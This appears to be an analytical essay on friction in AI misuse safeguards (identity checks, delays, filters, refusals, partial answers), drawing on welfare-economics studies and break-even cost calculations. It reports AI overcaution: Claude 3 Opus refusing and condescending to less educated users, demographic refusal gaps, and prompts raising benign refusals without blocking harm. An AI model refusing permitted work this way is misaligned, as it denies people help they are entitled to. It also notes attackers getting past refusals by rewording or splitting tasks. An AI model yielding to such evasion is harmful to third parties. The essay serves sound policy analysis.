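Verified access lets a company release a model to some users rather than to everyone or nobody. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, for example, describes a model available to vetted organisations through verification programmes. But knowing who the users are is not always enough. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it strengthened monitoring and controls. According to Johnson, one concern was that a model might take unauthorised actions by itself, and no check on the user can prevent that.

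### When the check fails honest people

OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published how many applicants they approve, or how many of those they refuse are legitimate. The second figure matters because a check can stop most harmful applicants even if most of the people it refuses are legitimate. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 of 10,000 applicants are harmful, and that a check passes 95% of legitimate applicants and 20% of harmful ones. The harmful share falls from 1 in 100 applicants to about 1 in 470 approved users. But the check refuses 495 legitimate applicants and 80 harmful ones, so about 86% of those refused are legitimate.

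An appeal could correct many of those errors, but applicants to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme have had little chance to make one. In an undated post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a self-described security researcher at a large company reported passing Persona's ID check and then being told that their identity could not be verified or their account was ineligible. The page gave them the option to try again, and they did so four or five times. An OpenAI staff member replied that the programme allowed no retries or appeals and that support could not explain the result.

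The researcher suspected a bug, possibly triggered by an earlier application made by mistake on behalf of an organisation. A teammate had got through after trying several devices, and Anthropic had approved the researcher at once. This is one person's account, and OpenAI may have had an undisclosed reason for the refusal, but an outsider can't tell a justified refusal from a software fault.

OpenAI now lets some applicants try again, but its support staff still cannot overturn a decision or give details of the checks behind it. OpenAI also said it had removed access from an unspecified number of individual Blue accounts after correcting a technical problem in its verification process. It asked the owners to apply again, with no guarantee of approval.

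Anthropic lets refused applicants reapply after seven days and encourages them to send stronger evidence. Reviews for Red Team Access are taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand. Both companies warn that their safeguards may still block legitimate work by verified users.

Stricter security can also lock out legitimate users. A member who loses every security key can recover an OpenAI account with a saved recovery key, but only after 48 hours. That delay gives the real owner time to notice a thief, but it could seriously harm a defender in the middle of an attack. A member who has also lost the recovery keys may never get the account back.

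An identity check also creates a privacy risk that a wait does not. An applicant has to trust both OpenAI and Persona with a government document, and after a leak cannot change their face or date of birth like a password. Verification can also link a legal name to a record of sensitive work. Anthropic's programme requires data retention by default so that the company can look for misuse, and a defender's record may describe flaws she has not yet fixed. Some organisations are exempt, and Anthropic is developing a way for eligible organisations to keep the data on infrastructure they control.

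### Has verification prevented misuse?

OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" but meaningfully reduce the risk when combined with other safeguards. That is reasonable, but neither company seems to have published figures that would test it.

The closest evidence concerns monitoring rather than identity checks. In September, Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reported that Anthropic had noticed a suspicious pattern of activity and cut off the users, who had hidden their location and the purpose of their work. One reached Claude from an unsupported region through servers in the United States, using an automatically generated account. Other requests came through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions.

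An identity check would probably have made the automatically generated account harder to use. It might have done much less about the platform, since real virologists have the credentials to pass. Anthropic's caution about military customers and the risk of diverted access is meant to address this problem, but it relies on judging institutions and governments as well as individuals.

Simply comparing misuse among verified and unverified users would be misleading. Verified users do more security work, so they would trigger more misuse alerts even if none of them meant harm. They also know the company has their names, so those who do mean harm may hide it better or do their most harmful work elsewhere.

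A company could learn more by testing its own check, as Anthropic did when it planted dangerous commands to find out whether people read permission prompts. It could hire testers to apply with borrowed identities, invented firms and chatbot-written descriptions, and count how many get through. It could also have a second team review a random sample of refusals without seeing the first decision. These tests would roughly estimate how often the check admits impostors and how often it refuses legitimate applicants, though hired testers may be less resourceful than a government's intelligence service. The company still wouldn't know what refused attackers did next.

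## Who gives up, and who bears the cost?

A company can review the applications it refused, but it has no record of legitimate users who never applied. Welfare agencies have the same problem, and economists have found ways to work out who is missing from the agencies' lists. The economists' studies are the best field evidence on who drops out when access gets harder. People in these studies differ in how much they need help or whether they would use it, not in whether they mean harm, so the studies are a better guide to the burden on benign users than to the behaviour of attackers.

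### When the local office closes

Social Security offices in the United States help people apply for disability benefits, though they do not decide who qualifies. Deshpande and Li compared areas that lost an office with areas that lost one several years later. After a closing, applications fell by 10%, but the number of new recipients fell by 16%.

If the closings had discouraged a random mix of applicants, the numbers of applicants and recipients would have fallen by the same percentage. Suppose 1,000 people would otherwise have applied and 500 would have qualified. After the closing, 900 apply and 420 qualify, a loss of 100 applicants (10%) and 80 recipients (16%). Some of those 80 may have applied without help and failed, perhaps for lack of a medical record, but the closing still affected eligible people more than ineligible ones.

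A summary by the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, breaks down the fall in applications.

| | Largest fall | Smallest fall |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 14% (did not finish high school) | 5% (college graduates) |
| Earnings before applying | 11% (up to $5,000 a year) | 4% (over $25,000) |
| Condition | 12% (mental) | 6% (musculoskeletal, such as back pain) |
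| Age | 13% (younger applicants) | 5% (over 50) |
| Severity | 34% (medium) | 3.3% (very high) |

The earnings figures are the reverse of what the simplest theory of waiting predicts, which is that low earners will be put off less because they lose less in wages for each hour they wait. People also gave up benefits over an added burden that seems small. At neighbouring offices, walk-in waits grew by 4.8 minutes and processing took 3.4 days longer. The journey grew by about 10 minutes by car or 37 by public transport. People acted as though their time was worth $100 an hour, over three times the $30 an hour ($0.50 a minute) used in the earlier examples.

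Deshpande and Li attribute 54% of the fall to congestion, which slows down help by phone as well as in person, and only 4% to the longer journey. An agency that had multiplied the extra minutes by an hourly wage would have badly underestimated how many people would give up. An AI company could make the same mistake if it assessed its delays this way.

Whether the closings did more harm than good depends on who the programme is meant to help. By the researchers' main estimate, the social cost was 5.4 times the government's savings. But if only people with severe conditions count as deserving, the closings did more good than harm, presumably because so many of those who gave up had moderate conditions. An AI company faces a similar choice when it decides whether a hobbyist's curiosity about malware counts as a legitimate need.

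### A short trip and a longer one

Making people apply had a better effect in Indonesia. *Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in 400 villages with a programme that pays poor families about $130 a year for six years. In half the villages, officials visited households they thought might be poor. They enrolled those that passed a test of about 30 questions on their home and possessions, such as whether they owned a motorbike. In the other half, people had to travel to a registration site and queue to take the same test.

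Recipients in the villages that required an application were poorer, consuming 21% less per person than recipients elsewhere. The very poorest households were also twice as likely to get the money in those villages. Only about 60% of the very poor applied, but the usual procedure missed even more of them.

Making the trip longer did not improve targeting further. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2013) reported in an earlier version, *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting*, that an extra 1.7 kilometres cut applications by about 17% among rich and poor alike. Requiring both spouses to attend did not improve targeting either. The researchers estimated that waits would have to triple, to nine hours or more, before they noticeably deterred the rich more than the poor. When they piloted very long queues, villagers organised set times to come back instead of standing in line.

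Alatas and colleagues found that the test at the end of the trip had the most effect on who applied. The poorest households rarely had more than a 40% chance of passing, but households with more than twice the target income had at most a 5% to 10% chance, so even a short trip deterred many better-off people. A longer trip mostly burdened the people who still applied. The researchers had expected that distance might be harder on the poor, who walk while richer people ride and who suffer more from losing a day's pay, but their estimates did not support either explanation.

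This suggests a way to deter people who value access highly, which a wait alone cannot do. With a test behind it, a cost *c* deters anyone for whom

*p* × *v* < *c*,

where *p* is the chance of passing and *v* is the value of getting through. Suppose that an application for verified access takes $20 worth of effort. A defender who values access at $50 and has a 90% chance of approval expects to gain $45, so she applies. A criminal who values it at $500 but has a 2% chance expects to gain only $10, so he does not. Lengthening the form until it took $46 worth of effort would lose the defender without deterring the criminal any further.

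The example works only if the criminal expects to fail and each attempt costs him $20. If a chatbot fills in the form for 25 cents, he will apply, and the company will have to rely on its review to stop him.

### Vouchers and letters

A small effort can screen well even without a test if the people it deters have nothing to gain. In western Kenya, the economist Pascaline Dupas and colleagues offered chlorine solution for drinking water to 1,118 parents of infants. Some could buy it at half price, some received it free, and some received monthly vouchers that they had to redeem for free bottles at a shop or clinic.

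*Improving the Targeting of Preventive Health Subsidies through Vouchers in Western Kenya*, a summary by the poverty research network J-PAL, reports that 34% of families who had free chlorine delivered had it in their water a few months later. The share was about the same among families given vouchers, but only 12% among those who had to pay a discounted price. Families redeemed only 40% of the vouchers, so the programme could achieve the same use with much less chlorine. J-PAL estimates that the vouchers screened out 88% of the households that would have accepted free chlorine without using it. Poorer households were more likely to redeem vouchers, while richer ones were more likely to buy at the discount.

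A family that dislikes the taste of chlorine has no use for a bottle of it, so even a short errand deters them from collecting one. In an AI interface, an extra click might similarly stop people from requesting long reports that they would never read, but it would not stop an attacker, who intends to use what he gets.

*Take-Up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019) tested the effect of making access easier rather than harder. It followed about 30,000 people aged 60 or over in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for food assistance but did not receive it. One third got a letter and a reminder saying that they probably qualified. Another third also got the number of a service that would help them apply by phone. After nine months, 6% of those who were not contacted had enrolled, compared with 11% of those who got only the letter and reminder and 18% of those who were also offered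 help.

The people who enrolled because they were prompted were less needy than those who enrolled without prompting. They qualified for smaller payments, had been less ill, and were more likely to be white and to speak English as their main language. This suggests that the usual obstacles had tended to screen out people with less need, which supports the old argument for ordeals.

About 70% of the people who got a letter offering a helpline never called, and they looked needier than those who did. Some may not have opened the letter. The results are also consistent with needier people underestimating what they would gain. In Finkelstein and Notowidigdo's model, a person who could receive a benefit *B* acts as though it were worth (1 + *ε*) × *B*, where *ε* is negative for someone who underestimates it. If *B* is $1,500 and *ε* is −0.95, the person acts as though the benefit were worth $75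 and will not fill in a form that takes $100 worth of effort. Observers might mistake this for having little need of food assistance.

These results differ partly because the obstacles did different things. In Kenya, people had to run a small errand to redeem a voucher that was worthless to non-users, and in Indonesia, they had to travel to take a test that better-off people expected to fail. The American closings took help away from people who were already struggling with a complicated form. Asking AI users to explain their purpose without offering help is more like the closings. The first small obstacle may also be the most selective, because it removes people who expect to gain almost nothing, while later ones increasingly remove people who would benefit.

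### Who would drop out of an AI service?

There appears to be no comparable field study of an AI product, so the likely effects on particular groups are mostly inferred from welfare research and the designs themselves.

Physical frictions clearly risk excluding or hurting disabled users. Someone with a tremor may be unable to hold down four keys, and moving a slider 225 times could be painful. An answer that disappears after 15 seconds may be useless to someone who uses a screen reader. Frictions that require concentration could exclude people with mental health conditions. After office closings, their applications for disability benefits fell twice as much as those of people with back pain and similar complaints. A company could offer an alternative route, but attackers could request it too, so it would need to be about as hard for them as the original.

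People with little time may leave even if an answer would be very useful to them. A nurse on a 15-minute break cannot wait ten minutes, and a delay that runs in the background does not help if she needs the answer before she goes back to her patients.

Long warnings and written explanations are harder for weak readers. The closings deterred nearly three times as large a share of high-school dropouts as of college graduates, though education is only a rough guide to reading ability. Second-language users face a similar burden if they have to explain themselves in English. They could use a chatbot to write the explanation, but so could an impostor. Letting people answer in any language would be better, provided the classifier or reviewer handles every language equally well.

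People without an accepted ID cannot pass an identity check, however much time they are willing to spend on it. People who cannot afford a paid plan are also shut out when the company requires one. The Kenyan experiment suggests that even a modest price can exclude people who would have made good use of a product, although a family buying chlorine is very different from a freelancer buying a subscription.

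Several frictions in a row can turn moderate differences between users into large ones. Suppose that each of three frictions lets through 90% of typical benign users but 70% of those who read poorly. If the chances are independent, 73% of the first group will pass all three, compared with 34% of the second. A company that tested each friction separately might never notice how few poor readers passed all three.

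### Do chatbots refuse some people more often?

The most direct evidence that models treat users unequally comes from models that are now out of date. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) put a short description of a user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions on science and common misconceptions, varying the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin. It also asked the questions without a description.

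Claude 3 Opus refused to answer less educated non-native speakers almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.61% when it had no description of the user. GPT-4 refused these users 0.03% of the time and Llama 3 1.83%, both slightly less than without a description. But all three models gave these users less accurate answers to the questions about misconceptions.

Some of Claude's refusals seem to have come from doubts about the user's ability. In one, it called a question too technical for someone from a small village. Others look more like safety measures, since Claude refused less educated users from Iran or Russia on topics such as weapons, drugs and nuclear power. When the researchers read the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of Claude's responses to less educated users and less than 1% of its responses to highly educated users.

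Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that most of their user descriptions were artificial and may have exaggerated the effect. Few people give a chatbot their biography, but a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may still know a user's education and country, so the test would be worth repeating on current models.

More recent studies vary the group that a prompt mentions rather than the group the user belongs to. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small open-weight models about people with mental health conditions, in situations such as renting a room or working together. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. When the researchers asked what action to take, for instance on a housing request, it refused 58 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans. Gemma 3 and Mistral refused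 none of either.

Results for other models vary just as much. *VISTA* (2026) tested six models on pictures of people from five ethnic groups. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% of the time for Asian people and 49.1% for Middle Eastern people. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of the time for Asian people and 35.4% for Black people. The other four models refused no more than 2.2% of the time for any group. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found high refusal rates when prompts named transgender people, Jews or Muslims. A higher rate could burden a group if the prompt asks for help, or protect it if the prompt asks for abuse.

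These studies do not show that a chatbot refuses a North Korean user more often than an American one. But people often mention their nationality, religion or illness when they ask about their own lives, so a model that is more likely to refuse prompts containing certain words could still create more friction for some users.

A company could easily overlook this, because audits for bias often discard refusals and examine only the answers. Kashif and colleagues ran seven automated bias tests with the refusals included, and none of them properly identified the gap. "I can't assist with that request" contains nothing offensive, so several tests scored most refusals as unbiased. Adding the refusals therefore made the model appear to treat North Koreans better, compared with Americans. One dictionary-based test showed a larger gap, but only because its list of hurtful words included "can".

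Even counting refusals is error-prone. Twenty of Llama's refusals used a curly apostrophe in "can't", and a search for the straight one missed them all. This made the refusal rate for North Koreans appear to be 1.15 times the rate for Americans, when it was 1.76 times. Kashif and colleagues recommend that audits report refusal rates for each group separately. To audit friction, a company would also need to know how many people in each group gave up, but it often has no record of users' education, language or disabilities. It could recruit volunteers from each group to try the interface and count how many finish.

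### Who gains and who pays?

Friction against misuse is meant mainly to protect people outside the transaction, such as the owner of a system that somebody wants to break into. They get this protection without having to wait or explain themselves, while most of the burden falls on users.

| Who | What they may gain | What they may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Third parties | Fewer attacks, frauds and abusive images | Protection that a deterred defender would have provided |
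| Benign users who stay | A safer service, sometimes fewer mistakes of their own | Time, effort and privacy |
| Benign users who leave | Little, except as members of the public | Help they needed |
| Relatives and colleagues | The same protection as other third parties | Time spent helping someone through the process |
| The company | Less blame for misuse, evidence about users | Customers, and the cost of running checks |

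The burden on relatives is easy to forget. Eyal and Herlitz (2020) point out in *Symposium*, their introduction to a set of papers on the ethics of ordeals, that moving a clinic out of town may mean elderly patients' wives and daughters have to drive them there. Similarly, a man who cannot complete an identity check on his phone may ask his daughter to do it.

Counting only the users who stay can also understate the total cost. Suppose 1,000 benign users face five minutes of friction, which would cost each of them $2.50 in time. Of these, 900 value the answer at $10 and stay, at a total cost of $2,250. The other 100 act as though the answer were worth $2, so they leave and appear to lose only $200 in total. But they may have underestimated its value, as the neediest people in Pennsylvania may have done. If the answer was really worth $50 to each of them, they lost $5,000, more than twice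 the cost to everyone who stayed.

### Too much friction or too little?

A company has an incentive to add too much friction if misuse hurts it more than its users' lost time does, and too little if customers can easily leave and the victims of misuse cannot hold it responsible.

For example, a friction might prevent $100,000 of harm to outsiders but cost benign users $300,000. Suppose the company would bear 10% of the harm, through lawsuits and bad publicity, but only 2% of the users' burden, through cancelled subscriptions. Adding the friction would save the company $10,000 and lose it $6,000, so it would go ahead despite the overall loss of $200,000.

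If the totals were reversed, the friction would prevent $300,000 of harm and cost users $100,000. A company that bears 1% of the harm and 20% of the burden would save $3,000 and lose $20,000 by adding the friction, so it would leave it out. The same company could make both mistakes with different products.

Companies therefore probably impose too much friction where misuse is rare but likely to make headlines, and on users who bring in little money. They probably impose too little where misuse is common and hard to trace, such as phishing, and on valuable customers who could switch to a competitor. Anthropic's early biology safeguards, which blocked many harmless questions, fit the first prediction. The company loosened them within months, which suggests that complaints or lost business can limit excessive friction. But one example cannot establish the pattern, and Anthropic may have been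 reacting to real uncertainty about the danger.

Health insurance shows the danger of friction that saves money for whoever imposes it. Many insurers require doctors to complete a good deal of paperwork to get approval before certain treatments. Eyal and Herlitz note that doctors often find this demoralising and that it tempts or forces them to do less than is best for their patients. An insurer saves money if the doctor gives up, whether or not the patient needed the treatment.

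An AI company that charges for each answer loses revenue when a user gives up, so it has less reason than an insurer to discourage requests. But on a free or flat-rate plan, each answer uses computing power and brings in no extra revenue. A slow safety check for those users could save the company money, and outsiders would find it hard to tell how much of the delay was necessary for safety.

### The ethics of ordeals

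Even an ordeal that sorts people well may treat some of them badly. Eyal and Herlitz begin by noting that people who truly need something have usually done nothing to deserve the hassle of getting it. They consider it wrong to impose some burdens, such as physical pain. They also discuss the objection that make-work schemes humiliate people by requiring them to work outside their expertise for support that some of them are entitled to.

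Few AI frictions are as degrading as that, but an interface can humiliate people by what it implies about them. Asking a security researcher to prove she is not a criminal treats her as a suspect for asking a question that is part of her job. The condescending refusals that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found were worse and served no obvious purpose. A company can remove much of this harm without weakening its safeguards by explaining that it cannot tell legitimate requests from harmful ones and that everyone who asks for this kind of help faces the same check.

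The unequal value of time is harder to deal with. The usual argument for waits over fees is that money is unequally distributed but everyone has 24 hours in a day. Eyal, Romain and Robertson make this point in an article reviewed on the legal scholarship site Jotwell. In *Rationing with time*, the philosopher Julie Rose (2020) objects that the relevant measure is how much free time people have, and that demands on people's time can deepen existing disadvantages. Someone with two jobs and young children has fewer spare hours than someone with one job and no children, so the same wait takes up a larger share of them.

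According to Eyal and Herlitz's summary, Rose also argues that lost time is harder to measure than lost money and may be impossible to compensate. An AI company can refund a defender it wrongly charged a $20 fee, but it cannot give back an hour it wrongly made her wait during an attack, and it does not know how much the delay harmed her. Rose concludes only that taking up people's time needs more justification than supporters of the practice have assumed, not that it is always wrong.

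Another contributor to the symposium, Anca Gheaus, argues that a time-consuming ordeal could narrow the gap between income groups while widening the gap between well-educated men and women. A designer who checks only whether an ordeal is fair to poor people could therefore miss its effect on women.

The main reply to these objections is that the alternatives may be worse. Hausman (2021), in *Ordeals, inequalities, moral hazard and non-monetary incentives in health care*, argues that fees such as co-payments reduce waste but increase inequality, and that ordeals are a feasible alternative, though "not a magic bullet". The results from Kenya support Hausman, since the vouchers kept use at 34% while the price cut it to 12%. A fee has the advantage that somebody receives the money, but this does not help people who cannot pay it.

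Refusal may be worse too, because it gives people no way to show how much they need something. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a user study of chatbot safeguards, found that direct refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial compliance the least negative. The way the chatbot responded explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people thought it was, while the user's intent explained less than 0.1%. People may dislike a refusal even when it is justified, so this is weak evidence about fairness, but it does suggest that a partial answer is often a better compromise than none. The study did not compare refusals with waits or identity checks, which could annoy users more than a quick refusal if they eventually get nothing.

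Eyal and Herlitz also raise the possibility of a mock ordeal, which would avoid most of the deadweight loss. A clinic tells a patient that she must wait six months for a specialist, and when she agrees, it lets her in at once because she has shown how much she wants the appointment. An AI company could do the same with a ten-minute delay. But this depends on deception and would stop working once people heard about it. If the company openly waived half of its ten-minute waits at random, the policy would deter users who cared only about the average wait no more than a five-minute wait would. A mock ordeal could work openly only if people dread the wait more than they mind it once it begins.

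## When is friction worth imposing?

Friction that people actually have to go through burdens benign users, so it is worth imposing only if it prevents enough harm to outweigh that burden. The burden is the time and effort of benign users who continue, plus the value lost by those who give up. The benefit is the number of harmful acts prevented, multiplied by the harm each would have done. An act that moves to another tool does not count as prevented.

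Companies rarely know how much harm a misuse would have done, so it is easier to work out how much it would need to do. The break-even harm is the damage each prevented act must do for the friction to be worth its cost:

break-even harm = total cost to benign users ÷ harmful acts prevented.

### A delay for everyone

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a service receives 1,000,000 requests and 0.1% of them are harmful. The company delays every answer by 12 seconds, which costs a benign user $0.10 if their time is worth $0.50 a minute. Benign users abandon 2% of their requests, losing $1 each time, and harmful users abandon 20% of theirs.

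| | Requests | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, user continues | 979,020 | $0.10 | $97,902 |
| Benign, user gives up | 19,980 | $1.00 | $19,980 |
| All benign | 999,000 | | $117,882 |
| Harmful, user gives up | 200 | | |

Dividing about $118,000 by 200 gives a break-even harm of about $590.

The company should compare this figure with the harm done by the acts the delay prevents, which may be very different from the average harm of all misuse. In an earlier example, 900 impulsive attempts would each do $10 of harm and 100 determined ones would each do $10,000, an average of about $1,000. If the delay stops only impulsive attempts, it costs $590 to prevent each $10 of harm, even though the average would seem to justify it.

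*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates the harm from AI-enabled cyberattacks by multiplying the number of additional attempts by their chance of success and the damage a successful attack would do. It assumes that AI draws less skilled people into the hardest kinds of intrusion, where most of them fail, so using the success rate of experienced attackers would overstate the harm. Using that rate may also overstate the harm that friction prevents, if the people who give up are the ones least likely to have succeeded.

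### Is security advice worth the effort?

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, made a similar calculation about the advice that security experts give to computer users. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that ignoring this advice was rational, not a result of laziness or ignorance as experts often assumed. By his rule, advice is worth following only if the effort it takes is less than the reduction in a person's chance of becoming a victim, multiplied by the harm to a victim.

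One of his examples is the advice to read web addresses carefully to avoid phishing. He valued the time of the about 180 million adults online in the United States at $14.50 an hour, twice the minimum wage. At that rate, a minute a day from each of them was worth $15.9 billion a year. He put direct losses from phishing at $60 million a year, or 33 cents per user.

Victims also lose time. If 0.37% of users fall victim each year and each spends ten hours sorting it out, the average loss is 2.2 minutes per user, worth about $96 million in total. Even if reading addresses stopped all phishing, it would cost about 100 times as much as it saved in money and time.

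The delay in the example could fail in the same way. It costs about $118 for each of the 1,000 harmful requests, so if those requests do less than $118 of harm on average, the delay costs more than the misuse.

Herley's figures can be challenged. Phishing losses may have been low partly because some people were already careful, and a few spare seconds may not be worth their share of an hourly wage. He acknowledged that data on attacks were scarce. He also noted that banks refunded most losses, so careful users made the effort while banks got much of the benefit. That helps explain why users ignore advice, but it doesn't show that the advice is bad for society. The difference between a user's interests and society's matters more for AI misuse, where the victim is usually someone other than the user.

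His calculation may also leave out how prompts affect other warnings. In *The security cost of cheap user interaction*, Böhme and Grossklags (2011) argue that every false alarm or unnecessary prompt uses up attention that other warnings need.

In the main experimental reply, *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018) gave 150 online workers simulated bank accounts that could pay out up to $5 in real money. They told each worker the chance of being hacked and how much protection entering a texted code at every login would give. More than half made the choice with the better expected payoff, counting their time, and workers did so more often when the risk was high. People do respond to the stakes, at least when told the exact odds.

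Redmiles and colleagues then estimated the effect of such codes on 1,000 workers on a real platform. They assumed that a quarter of the workers had a 20% chance of being hacked in a year and the rest a 1% chance. Requiring codes from everyone would take $275 worth of time a week and prevent $148 of losses. Requiring them only from workers for whom the benefit exceeded the cost would take $32 worth of time and prevent $128 of losses, which is 86% of the benefit for 12% of the cost.

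The risks in this estimate are arbitrary, as Redmiles and colleagues say. But Herley also recommended focusing on the people most at risk, so the two papers agree that imposing friction on everyone can be wasteful even when imposing it on some people is worthwhile.

### Delaying only suspicious requests

An AI company can run a filter first and delay only the requests it flags. Suppose the filter catches 80% of the harmful requests in the example and wrongly flags 1% of the benign ones. The company then delays 800 harmful requests and 9,990 benign ones. If users react to the delay as before, it costs benign users about $1,180 and prevents 160 harmful acts. The break-even harm falls from about $590 to about $7.40 per act, so the delay is worthwhile even against impulsive attempts that do $10 of harm.

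Extending the delay from flagged requests to all requests would prevent only 40 more acts. It would cost benign users another $116,700, or about $2,900 for each additional act prevented.

The general formula is

break-even harm = *n* × (*f* ÷ *s*) × *c* ÷ [*a* × (1 − *d*)].

Here *n* is the number of benign requests for each harmful one, *f* is the share of benign requests the filter flags, and *s* is the share of harmful requests it catches. The friction costs a benign user *c* on average, including the losses of those who give up. In the example, *c* is 11.8 cents. Harmful users abandon a share *a* of the requests that meet the friction, and displacement undoes a share *d* of the resulting benefit. With no filter, *f* and *s* are both 1.

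The table changes one assumption at a time. The displacement figure comes from the earlier example in which 80 of 100 deterred attempts moved to another model and succeeded there 90% as often.

| Assumption changed | Break-even harm, everyone delayed | Break-even harm, flagged requests delayed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $590 | $7.40 |
| 1 request in 100 is harmful | $58 | $0.73 |
| 1 request in 10,000 is harmful | $5,900 | $74 |
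| Filter flags 5% of benign requests | $590 | $37 |
| Filter catches 40% of harmful requests | $590 | $15 |
| Displacement undoes 72% of the benefit | $2,100 | $26 |
| Benign users who give up lose $50 each | $5,500 | $69 |

Some current filters are less accurate than the one in the example. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares several filters, each set to flag at most 5% of safe requests in a test. The best caught 78.6% of harmful requests and the next best 66.1%. With the other numbers unchanged, the break-even harm would be about $37 for the best filter and $45 for the next best. The best filter caught only 61.1% of harmful requests about chemical weapons, and another filter caught more, so a filter that does well on average can still be weak where the harm could be greatest.

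A model from DeepSeek caught only 46.6% at the same setting, which puts the break-even harm at about $63. Yet it nearly matched the best filter on F1, a score that combines the share of harmful requests caught with the share of flags that are correct. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) explains that such scores can mislead because benchmarks contain far more misuse than real traffic does, which raises the share of correct flags. A company can avoid this problem by setting the filter's threshold on benign traffic. Even then, if the filter gives its highest possible score to 3% of benign requests, any threshold that flags anything will flag at least 3% of them.

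The right threshold also depends on how much harm the delay would prevent. Using the example's figures for cost and abandonment, if each prevented act would do $10 of harm, a delay is worthwhile only when at least about one in 18 delayed requests is harmful. If each would do $10,000 of harm, about one in 17,000 is enough. A company could therefore delay nearly every request for help with a very dangerous task, but only the most suspicious requests for an insulting poem.

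The calculation assumes that harmful users who trip the filter are as likely to give up as any others, which may not be true. If only flagged requests are delayed, careful attackers can tell when to try a different wording. False positives may also fall repeatedly on the same people. If all 9,990 came from 1,000 security professionals, each would face about ten delays, while most users would face none.

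### Refusing or giving a partial answer

A refusal stops more harmful requests than a delay, but benign users lose the whole answer. Refusing all the flagged requests would stop 800 harmful ones and, if answers are worth $10 on average to benign users, cost those users $99,900. That is 640 more harmful requests stopped than with the delay, at an additional cost of about $154 each. In this example, the company should answer at once if each act would do less than $7.40 of harm, impose a delay if it would do between $7.40 and $154, and refuse if it would do more.

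A refusal is less useful if the user can get around it by rewording the request. Uppaal and colleagues gave models five wordings of each ambiguous request. On average, the models responded safely to all five only 53% of the time. In another 25% of cases, they responded safely to some wordings and unsafely to others, so an attacker could benefit from trying again.

Refusals can also burden benign users without stopping anyone. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested an added instruction that made a model readier to refuse. The instruction raised the share of benign requests that went unanswered from 8% to 39%. Because it blocked nothing harmful, no level of harm would justify those extra refusals. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) finds more generally that such instructions have more effect on how readily models refuse than on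 how well they tell harmful requests from benign ones.

A partial answer can be better than both refusal and delay if the company can leave out the part that attackers need. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give such answers, as Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They rated each answer from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, then multiplied the two ratings. A dangerous answer therefore scored zero however helpful it was, and a safe alternative scored higher than a bare refusal.

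In a controlled comparison, human reviewers judged 90% of this method's answers safe, against 87% for a model trained to refuse. They found this method's answers more helpful 53% of the time and the other model's 30% of the time. On dangerous biology questions, about 15% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 43% for the older o3, though the two models differed in other ways too.

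Vagueness alone does not make an answer safe. Uppaal and colleagues found that 58% of general, high-level answers to ambiguous requests were unsafe, close to the 52% for direct answers. Models may have given general answers to the riskier requests, so this does not show that vagueness made answers less safe. But when models turned the request into a safer task and helped with that, only 19% of answers were unsafe. For example, a chatbot asked how to get into a locked account could explain how to use the provider's official recovery process.

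Partial answers are also easy to miscount. *RefusalBench* (2026) found that all three versions of Claude Opus it tested refused every biology prompt that could serve either research or harm. DeepSeek R1 refused none outright but answered some only in part. Among models that often gave partial answers, about a third of those answers cited a safety concern. The rest may have been incomplete for other reasons, such as lack of knowledge.

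Users may not realise that an answer is partial. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, people disliked partial answers less than refusals, but those answers were deliberately vague and included no notice that anything was missing. A defender who received one might think she had the full answer and leave a flaw unpatched. Telling her what was left out would be safer, even if she liked the answer less.

### Asking what the user means

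A clarifying question adds little friction and can help benign users who would otherwise be refused. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) simulated 5,970 conversations that began with a request that looked harmful but had a benign purpose. The first replies from 14 models gave users 10.5% to 37.6% of the information they needed. After users explained themselves, the range rose to 37.0% to 75.2%. Users who only complained or repeated the request gained much less.

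The explanations also led to riskier answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 or more means harmful, average harmfulness rose from 1.4 to 2.7 for GPT-5.4 and from 1.5 to 3.9 for Qwen3-Next. Part of the rise may reflect the scoring, which used the worst reply in each conversation. But models that started out cautious ended up about as harmful as the others, so an initial refusal gave little lasting protection.

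All the simulated users had benign purposes, so the experiment shows that questions can reduce the harm from false positives, but not that they can screen out attackers. A question is most useful when an honest answer would change what help the user should get, as when someone asking about a poison wants to protect a dog. It is least useful when the benign and harmful versions of a task require exactly the same help.

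*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes ignoring stated purposes altogether. It rates a request on how much of an attack it would complete, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise it requires, how much it would help defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for it. These ratings correspond roughly to parts of the break-even calculation. Friction does a lot of harm when a request is common and helps defenders, and a lot of good when a request is rare and would complete most of a dangerous attack.

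They suggest companies could use the ratings to set different rules for verified users, or to allow advice but stop an agent from carrying it out. The ratings come from experts, who sometimes disagree. Each rating also covers only one request, so an attacker could split an intrusion into steps that each look harmless.

### Fees and deposits

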